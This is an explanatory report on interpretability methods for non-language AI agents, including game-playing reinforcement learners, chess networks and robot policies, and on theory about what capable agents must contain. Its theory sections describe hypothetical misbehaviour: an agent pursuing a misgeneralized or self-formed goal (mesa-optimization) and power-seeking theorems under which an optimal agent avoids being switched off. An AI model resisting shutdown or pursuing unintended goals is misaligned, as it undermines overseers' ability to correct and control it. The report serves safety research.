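# Interpreting the internals of AI agents that do not use language: reinforcement learners, planners and robots

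## What these agents are and how researchers look inside them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most recent work is on language models, but a smaller body of work studies networks that act by playing games, finding their way through mazes or moving robot arms. Some of these networks accept instructions in words, but they output moves or motor commands.

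A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by numbers called weights, which are set during training. For each input, every unit in a layer produces a number called its activation. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and overwrite all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they stand for. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to training, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

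### Learning from reward

Many of these agents acquired their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a simple example, an agent starts on one square of a five-by-five grid with a coin in the top-right corner. At each step, the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the grid, and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while every other step gives no reward.

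The policy network turns the picture into a probability for each action, for example 0.55 for up, 0.40 for right, 0.03 for left and 0.02 for down, and the program samples the next move from those probabilities. During training, an algorithm runs many thousands of episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable.

"Than expected" is where the value function comes in. It estimates the total future reward from a given situation, usually with later rewards counting for less:

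G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount a little below 1. The value of a square is the average of G over the episodes that start there. With γ = 0.9, if the agent walks straight to the coin, a square one step away from it has a value of 10, a square two steps away has a value of 9, and a square three steps away has a value of 8.1. If the agent wanders, the last two squares have lower values, because value depends on the policy the agent follows.

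The trained policy network usually receives only the picture as input. Reward shaped its weights during training but is not used afterward. The network need not contain anything that corresponds to "coin", let alone to "reward".

### Three families of agents

The grid agent is model-free: its designers gave it no explicit component that predicts how the environment will change. (Training can still produce something that works like planning, as happened in an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.)

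Other systems have a planner, a world model or both. In the grid, a world model would predict that "right" moves the agent one square to the right, and a planner would compare sequences such as up-up-right and right-up-up before choosing the first step. The boundary is not always sharp. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a policy network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass.

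Robot controllers are the remaining family. The recent ones are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train them on recorded demonstrations rather than by reward. Their outputs differ in form, which matters for interpretability. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines two of these models. OpenVLA expresses each action as seven discrete choices, each from 256 steps on a scale, while π0.5 produces short stretches of continuous movement.

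### Why watching the agent is not enough

In the grid, the coin always lay in the top-right corner. An agent that heads for coins and one that heads for that corner would therefore take the same actions and earn the same reward in every training episode, however many there were. Researchers could tell the two apart by moving the coin, which is an obvious test in so small a world. In a richer one, many features may coincide with the reward, and nobody can vary them all. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a real network of this kind, trained on mazes whose cheese always lay within the top-right five-by-five squares. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

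Barez and colleagues point out that two models can match in every observed input and output yet compute their answers in quite different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut. They add that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

More detailed records of behaviour help. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) sample actions from a policy, run each one forward in a simulator, and repeat the process to build a tree of what the agent tends to do over the next several steps. In their case study, the tree showed later behaviour that an explanation of any single step left out, although it still describes only what the agent does.

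Researchers can ask a language model to write out its reasoning, though the answer may be unreliable. They can also use the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the words the network would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. Jin and colleagues explain that the logit lens does not work for robots because a robot's action is a point in a space of movements, not an entry in a vocabulary, so there are no words to translate the activation into.

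### The tools

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect the output. Researchers usually take the score the network gives to one action, such as "up", and compute how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly. The most influential pixels appear brightest. If the coin is bright, its pixels matter to this choice, but the map doesn't show how the network uses them. Barez and colleagues also report that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. They add that researchers have shown some methods to be insensitive to the network's parameters, which means their maps can hardly explain what the network learned in training.

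A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a layer of the agent's network carries a particular piece of information, such as whether the coin lies to the agent's left. Researchers run the agent through many situations, store the layer's activations, and label each situation with the correct answer. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations and test it on new situations. High accuracy means that the layer carries the information, but the network may not use it.

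To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene on it. One method, ablation, removes a component's contribution to see what stops working. Researchers can set the component's activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both versions are imprecise, because an activation may carry the coin's position, the agent's own position and the layout of the walls, and ablation removes all three.

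Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a carefully chosen run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, lays it out as three passes through the network. Applied to the grid, they go like this:

1. Run the network on a picture with the coin at the top left, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a picture that differs only in having the coin at the top right, and note the action probabilities.
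3. Run the second picture again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first run.

If the agent now turns left, that activation carries information about the coin's position that the agent uses to choose its direction. The walls and starting square are the same in both pictures, so they cannot explain the change. For the same reason, the experiment cannot detect a component that responds only to walls. The choice of inputs therefore matters. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to a chess position and kept those that altered a strong network's choice but barely affected a weaker network, to isolate what the strong one had learned beyond simple patterns. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist on which auditors confirm that the altered input resembles what the model normally receives and measurably shifts its behaviour.

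The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a component's activations from an altered run into a normal one tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying them from the normal run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose an agent steps forward only when one component signals "coin ahead" and another signals "path clear". Disrupting either one stops the step, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so only the necessity test finds them. If instead two components each signal "coin ahead" and either is enough, disrupting one changes nothing, and only the sufficiency test finds them. In language models, backup components have compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the main one, so a simple ablation would have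 greatly understated the main component's importance.

Patching needs a separate pass through the network for every component, which takes a lot of compute when the network is large. Attribution patching approximates the result with less compute by multiplying the difference between the two saved activations by the sensitivity of the output to that activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a first-order expansion, meaning it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

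Steering adds to a network's activations instead of replacing them. One common method averages the activations over situations with some property, subtracts the average over situations without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the agent runs. If a vector built from "coin on the left" makes the agent go left when no coin is there, the vector has some influence on the agent's behaviour. But a large enough addition will disturb almost any network, so researchers also need to check that the effect is in the direction they predicted.

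All of these methods run into a problem of units. A network typically represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several of them and each quantity spreads over several units. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull them apart. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list z of "features", only a few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds h from that list. In a common form, training minimizes

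‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the features, and β sets how heavily activity counts against the result. No labels are necessary. Some versions simply keep a fixed number of the largest features and discard the rest: *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses 2,048 features with at most 64 active at once. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a game-playing agent, adds a third term to the sum, which rewards the autoencoder when the agent's action scores can be recovered from z, so that the features keep what matters for behaviour.

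Features also give researchers a convenient way to steer a network. Multiplying a set of features by a factor α changes the layer's activations by (α − 1) Σ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the current strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the features, and setting it to 2 doubles their strength. But a sparse autoencoder is a model of the network, and it can be wrong. It may lack the concept a researcher is looking for, or contain features that play no part in the original computation. Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a deception mechanism in such a model therefore does not show that the original network has none. The same must hold for an unwanted drive in a robot.

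Anomaly detection checks only whether the system is in an unusual state. Engineers record activations over many ordinary episodes, summarize them (for instance, by each feature's mean and typical spread), and raise an alarm when a new state is too far from the record. They might set the threshold so that 99 in 100 ordinary steps stay below it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder's features for the related task of detecting failures. An alarm indicates that a state is rare, but rare states are not necessarily dangerous. The method will also count a bad tendency as normal if that tendency was already active when engineers compiled the record.

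### Measuring the effect of a patch

A patch rarely flips an action outright. More often it shifts the probabilities, and researchers need a number for the shift. If p is the probability of the action in question, the measure is

effect = log(p/(1 − p)) before the patch − log(p/(1 − p)) after it

with natural logarithms. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the action, hence the name log-odds.

Suppose the grid agent chooses "right" with probability 0.80, and a patch lowers this to 0.50. The odds drop from 4 (0.80/0.20) to 1 (0.50/0.50), and the effect, measured as the drop in log-odds, is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. In another position the agent chooses "right" with probability 0.99, and the same patch lowers this to about 0.961. The probability falls by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 30 in the first position, but the odds again fall by a factor of four, from 99 to 24.75,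 so the effect is again 1.39.

Researchers prefer log-odds to probabilities because a network's components add to or subtract from a raw score for each option, and a final step converts the scores to probabilities. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component always adds 2 to one score, but the probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The change in log-odds is much closer to the component's actual contribution. Jenner and colleagues report that one patch in their chess network lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. A patch that merely damages the network will also pull a confident choice towards chance, so they patched all the other squares of the board for comparison.

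### What changes when the network acts

Most of these tools matured on language models that use the transformer architecture, as today's chatbots do. Whether the tools carry over to other architectures is an open question, and Barez and colleagues devote a section of their survey to it. The section is organized by architecture and does not cover reinforcement learners separately, but several of its points apply to them.

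Many game agents process images with convolutional networks, which compute each activation from a small patch of the layer below. Because of this, positions in a channel (one grid of activations laid out like the input) often correspond to places in the agent's world. In a maze agent, for example, a researcher can see where in the maze a channel is active. Barez and colleagues suggest that this locality may yield more modular circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation) than transformers have, but large-scale studies are scarce. Transformer activations can also correspond to places. Leela, a chess-playing transformer, gives each square its own set of activations, and Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move tends to be stored in the activations of the squares involved.

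Many agents also carry a memory from one step to the next, so a patch at step 10 may change the action at step 14 without changing the action at step 10. Barez and colleagues list questions that work on transformers has not addressed, including how such recurrent networks store and update information and how to trace causes across the updates.

An agent's actions also alter its next observation, so small internal errors can grow. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the activations of one OpenVLA layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, nearly perfect by the usual offline standard, but the robot's success rate in simulation fell from 68% to zero. Small errors had shifted OpenVLA's discrete choices, and the shifts compounded until the arm typically stalled. Once the arm stopped moving, the camera image stopped changing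 too, and nothing pushed the policy out of the stall. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% under the same treatment. A result from single, frozen observations may therefore not hold over a whole episode, and whole episodes are resource-intensive to run.

Agents in simulators, however, have one large advantage for researchers, who can read the simulator's true state directly. Researchers can label data for a probe automatically, since the program records exactly where the coin is, and they can build two worlds that differ in one object or replay a moment as often as they like. Some of this also helps with naming features. Jin and colleagues match features to events in the robot arm's path, such as a grasp or a release, instead of reading the texts on which a feature is active. Most of these conveniences disappear for a robot in a real kitchen.

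### Drives, conflicts and a ladder of evidence

In this report, a drive is a lasting tendency to bring about some outcome, whether designers built it in or training produced it. The word does not imply that the agent feels anything. If the grid agent heads for the top-right corner from any starting square, even when walls are added and the coin is elsewhere, it has a drive towards that corner, although nobody built that drive in.

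A submodule conflict occurs when two parts of one system favour different actions in the same situation. Action probabilities alone are not enough to establish one. An agent that gives 0.5 to "up" and 0.5 to "right" may have one component that favours the coin and another that favours the corner, or a single component that rates both routes equally. Ablation can distinguish these cases. If there is a conflict, removing one component should tip the agent towards "up" and removing the other should tip it towards "right". Opposed components do occur in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe some that consistently work against the correct answer, so disrupting them improves performance.

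Barez and colleagues arrange interpretability methods along a spectrum from correlation to cause. For judging claims about agents it helps to turn this into a ladder with four rungs:

1. The information is present. A probe can read the coin's position from the activations.
2. The network uses the information. Patching those activations changes where the agent goes.
3. Researchers know the mechanism. They can follow the coin's position from the picture through particular components to the action scores, and interventions along the way have the effects that this account implies.
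4. The account predicts behaviour in new cases. Before anyone runs the agent in a grid with two coins, or none, researchers state what it will do, and they turn out to be right.

Studies do not always climb the rungs in order. Researchers may be able to make good predictions with a steering vector without understanding its mechanism well. A well-tested mechanism may also fail to give reliable control in other settings, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's open problems. Claims about drives depend most on the fourth rung, because a lasting tendency must appear in situations other than those used to discover it.

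## Theory: what a capable agent must contain

Researchers can draw some conclusions about an agent's internals without access to its activations. If an agent succeeds at enough different tasks, its choices must carry information about its environment, and several theorems quantify how much. Theorists have also made arguments about drives that nobody specified, but they have not yet proved anything about such drives in trained networks.

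### From good performance to a world model

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) was an early attempt to show what a capable agent must contain. People often take it to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem is much weaker. It establishes only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

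Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns agents that cope with change. They treat the environment as a set of variables that influence one another. A causal model records which variables influence which, and how, so it can predict what happens when someone alters one. The agent receives a description of the alteration and has to choose well without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment acts on diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

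They prove that if an agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) is small under all such alterations, then in almost every environment its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the result. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. The proof assumes that the agent can cope with alterations to every variable and that its decision does not affect the environment. The second assumption excludes robots and most game players. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without that assumption, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequential decisions in 2025.

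*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals instead of new environments. The agent acts in a single environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where it can get from any state to any other. It sees the whole state and does not randomize. Each goal it receives is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this square, then land on that one at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth N, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

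Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound tightens as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. It applies even to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the goals must then be about ten times as deep to give the same accuracy.

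### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that one square of the grid from the previous section is icy. Moving right from it works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The grid has no coin, and the agent accepts goals. A researcher who does not know the 0.7 can recover it like this:

1. Give the agent an either-or goal. It can move up first, then try the icy move ten times and succeed at most k times. Or it can move down first, then try the icy move ten times and succeed more than k times. The first move only signals which option the agent has taken.
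2. Start with k = 0, where "more than k" is almost certain to be easier, and raise k by one each time.
3. Record the k at which the agent's first move changes from down to up, and divide it by ten.

At k = 6, "at most 6" has a probability of 0.35 and "more than 6" has 0.65, so a perfect agent moves down. At k = 7, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it moves up. The estimate of p is therefore 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate of p is less precise. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21 (two sub-goals per attempt, plus the first move). For a perfect agent, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at this depth. With a thousand attempts, this limit falls to 0.0145.

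The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the icy move worked only 1% of the time, the theorem would permit an error of about 0.03 after ten attempts, three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still encode nothing about an unlikely accident.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents need no world model if their goals concern only the next step. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to produce the desired outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

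They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate. At goal depth 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model learned from this experience. The experiment shows that researchers can extract a model from behaviour alone, but it does not test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

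### How far the theorems reach

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for its first move and reveal nothing. The paper also proves the result for agents that see only part of the state, or none of it.

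Cifuentes explains how such a strong result is possible. The test goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all ten attempts. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it must know the one probability in question and do enough arithmetic to compare the options. He notes that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

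Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee for every goal with an average over goals, which is closer to how engineers measure performance. He also derives a need for memory. Suppose an agent sees the same picture in two episodes, but earlier in one of them it pressed a switch that opened a door out of view. If the two cases call for opposite choices, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them must often choose wrongly in at least one.

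Two of Nayebi's corollaries bear on conflicts inside an agent. The first, which he calls informational modularity, is that when tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions each group needs. A single layer could hold all of these distinctions mixed together, so the result does not imply separate components that might conflict. The second is that when the same observation calls for different actions under different hidden conditions, memory must track the condition. Nayebi compares such variables to the bodily and emotional signals that modulate behaviour in animals, but he does not claim that the agent feels anything.

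These results do not show where the model is or what form it takes. A huge table that lists the best action for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and a researcher could extract the transition probabilities from it, yet no part of the table predicts anything. They acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* narrows down the location somewhat by considering agents that receive no label for their task or environment. Such an agent has to infer its situation from experience, so what it knows about the situation must be in its memory.

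The 2025 theorem does not apply to most game agents, including the original grid agent, because they accept no goals. It is more relevant to robots that follow varied instructions, though nobody has shown that a real robot meets the theorem's conditions.

### Learned optimizers

All these theorems concern structure that the tasks require, but an unplanned drive is structure that training neither required nor penalised. While the coin lay in the corner, a drive towards the corner did not reduce the grid agent's reward, so no proof from its training performance can establish or rule out such a drive.

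*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) offers a hypothesis about how a network could come to pursue a goal of its own. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network it produces usually isn't an optimizer; an image classifier, for example, applies what it has learned without searching. But training could also produce a network that runs a search itself, perhaps by comparing routes against some internal standard of success. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's standard match the one used in training.

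In the grid, a network that searched for routes to the corner and one with a simple habit of moving up and right would both earn full reward throughout training. Walls would help to tell them apart, because the searching network would find a way round while the habitual one would probably get stuck. The searching network is more worrying because it would competently pursue the wrong goal in places it had never seen.

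The paper leaves open which conditions lead training to produce optimizers. The world-model theorems make it more plausible that a network has one ingredient of search, the ability to predict the results of actions, but they do not imply that the network searches or what it searches for. Evidence on those points has to come from studying networks themselves, such as the Sokoban agent in a later section.

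### Counting reward functions

Another argument for unplanned drives starts from the fact that many goals call for the same intermediate steps. Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to one room, A, and the right corridor to three, B, C and D, all equally far away. The corridors give no reward. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there and collects that room's reward at every step.

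If we give the four rooms different rewards at random, each has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so an optimal agent goes right for three-quarters of the possible reward functions. Swapping rewards shows the same thing. When A is best, swapping its reward with that of B, C or D makes going right optimal, so every assignment that favours the left has three counterparts that favour the right.

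If A stands for being switched off, the optimal agent avoids it under most reward functions, even though none was designed to reward survival. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) generalizes this kind of count in theorems about environments with suitable symmetries. It defines a state's power, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards in the example are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reward averages 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right.

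A state with more power is not always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time. The same figures arise in a building with two doors. The left door opens onto a hall with room A and a passage to a second hall, which has rooms B and C. The right door opens directly onto the second hall. The agent can reach all three rooms from the left hall, but it should go there only if A is best, because going that way to B or C is a detour.

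A more serious objection is that these results concern optimal policies, which training may not produce. Engineers also don't draw reward functions at random. The count still holds for some imperfect agents. For example, an agent that always settled for the second-best room would also go right three-quarters of the time. But the count depends on training treating the rooms alike, so that swapping two rooms' rewards also swaps how often agents end up in them.

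Real training can easily break that condition. At first the agent explores more or less at random, so it enters A half the time and each of the other rooms a sixth of the time. Because it has more chances to learn the way to A, it may settle there even if B is better. The theorems therefore give a reason to look for a drive to keep options open, but they do not give the probability that a particular trained agent has one.

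### Many tendencies instead of one goal

Turner later helped to develop a different picture of what training produces. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, starts from how people acquire values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a value as something that influences decisions when particular contexts activate it. For instance, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. This forms a "shard" that affects later decisions in similar situations.

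*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an overview of the programme, describes the programme's aim as explaining how reinforcement learners' rewards relate to the values they learn. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and the agent need not come to want reward itself. The grid agent could have separate tendencies to approach visible coins and to head for the corner, because both led to reward during training. If a researcher moved the coin, the agent's direction would depend on which tendency the new picture activated more strongly. The maze-solving network fits this description because its goals depend on context.

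If shard theory is right, an agent may have no single goal, and conflicts between its submodules should be common. The theory is less clear about what happens as agents become more capable. In the post *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make human values less tied to particular contexts. An agent with a planner might likewise judge every plan by one value function, whatever the context. A partial reply on LessWrong's *shard theory* page is that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. They might then reach steady compromises that look like one goal from outside.

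Behaviour alone may not show what an agent contains. Richens and colleagues point out that some theorems can assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that moves at random, so the assignment is little evidence of what is inside it. Someone could also describe the grid agent as having a single goal, "the coin when it is near, otherwise the corner". A network that computed this rule in one place and a network with two separate tendencies could make the same move in every grid, so distinguishing them would require an intervention such as ablation.

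## Reading activations without changing them

The simplest way to study a trained agent is to record the activity inside its network as it acts, without changing the network, and look for patterns that people recognise. Researchers can do this for thousands of situations with few resources, so it often provides the first evidence about an agent. Most of this evidence belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder in the first section, because it shows that information is present but not whether the network uses it.

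### Saliency maps for Atari games

Many early deep reinforcement learners played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, 2017) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed, to find out which regions mattered. Blurring removes details such as the exact position of a ball. Repeating it across the screen gives a saliency map, and each frame had one map for the network's policy and another for its value estimate. These maps were clear enough to help look for the causes of bad decisions in games the agents played badly, whereas the usual maps, which rely on the output's sensitivity to single pixels, were generally poor.

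Breakout shows how people reason from such maps. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then clears the top rows from behind. The tunnel can be very bright on a saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this with a version of the game whose state researchers can set directly. They moved the objects and let the game draw a normal picture, whereas blurring produces a picture the game would never show. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area on the map should have followed the tunnel as they slid the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel appeared fainter on the map when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not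 restore the original pattern. The map is therefore not evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels, though the agent may still habitually aim at tunnels where it usually makes them.

Their second case was Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, typically because it died earlier, so the score did affect its play. Yet the score stayed about as bright under every change. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.27, so the map gave little indication of how much each change would matter.

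In the third case, the pattern itself was an illusion. To the researchers watching the game, enemies looked brighter when they were near the player. But when the researchers measured 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness for the five enemies, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses and stating each hypothesis precisely enough that an experiment could refute it.

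### Objects in CoinRun

A map of the input shows which parts matter to the network's output, but not what the network represents them as. To find that out, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a hidden layer. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which it has to avoid saws, enemies and lava and reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value function approximates the agent's chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay. The agent saw one small image at a time, had no memory, and failed about 1 level in 200.

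They extracted the network's features in three steps:

1. They took a few thousand frames and calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the value estimate. This meant scaling the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations, averaging the estimate's sensitivity to each activation along the way, and multiplying that average by the activation. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer at zero.
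2. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns, to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a handful of features.
3. They found the image patches to which each feature responded most strongly, and named it accordingly: "coin", "saw", "enemy moving left".

The procedure factorizes contributions instead of raw activations, so it favours features that affect the value estimate. The extra training term in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* has a similar purpose.

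The features helped explain some odd changes in the agent's value estimate. At one point the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, although no new danger had appeared, because the saw feature responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. At another point it rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Hilton and colleagues call these errors hallucinations. Both were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody could have found them by watching it play.

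To check the labels, they edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the saw feature. Collisions with saws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. This result is much stronger evidence of what the feature does than a plausible label is. But when they made saws invisible to the unedited agent, collisions with saws ended 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

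The sign of a contribution can also mislead. Suppose the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same, but in the second case the wall would seem to be a bad sign for the agent. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, the coin feature is also limited as evidence of the agent's goal. A network that raises its estimate when it detects a coin may still have a policy that heads for the end of the level rather than the coin, as the grid agent might head for the corner.

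### Varied training and readable features

The clearest features represented whole objects, which are also what CoinRun rearranges between game levels. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops readable features at a given level of description, such as objects, if and only if training varies enough at that level. To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of game levels. Two researchers who didn't know how many game levels each agent had trained on then judged how many of its features made sense. The table shows their average ratings across two agents for each number of game levels.

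| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The interpretability ratings were subjective, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels from the value curves, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

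More recently, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five agents on the same game, three of which received an additional reward for curiosity. In one version of this reward, a network predicts the output of a second, fixed network, and the agent earns more when the prediction is poor, as it usually is in unfamiliar scenes. Saliency maps covered 33.0% to 37.6% of the picture for the curious agents and 28.1% and 31.5% for the other two. Pandev concludes that curiosity broadens attention.

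That conclusion needs better evidence. The gap between the nearest curious and ordinary agents is only 1.5 percentage points, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance. The agent with the narrowest coverage also barely learned the game. Pandev's scores for the quality of internal representations come from a separate network trained on the frames each agent collected, so they describe the scenes the agents visited, not the agents' activations. All five agents trained on just ten levels, well below the number at which Hilton and colleagues began to find many interpretable features.

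### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

To use a probe, researchers instead choose a concept first and then look for it in the activations. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Like Leela, it combines a network with a search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies only the network, which has 20 blocks of layers with 16,384 activations at the end of each.

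They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the overall score, among others. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and whether a player has both bishops. Using positions from human games, they trained a linear probe for each concept at every block and at many points in training, with a penalty that made the probe rely on few activations. For concepts with a continuous scale, they measured accuracy on new positions as

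r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Many concepts became easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Stockfish's overall score was almost unreadable at first, but from step 64,000 it could be predicted from the activations after ten blocks with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts never appeared, especially ones about pawns, but the penalty may have made the pawn concepts harder to find because pawns are numerous and spread over the board.

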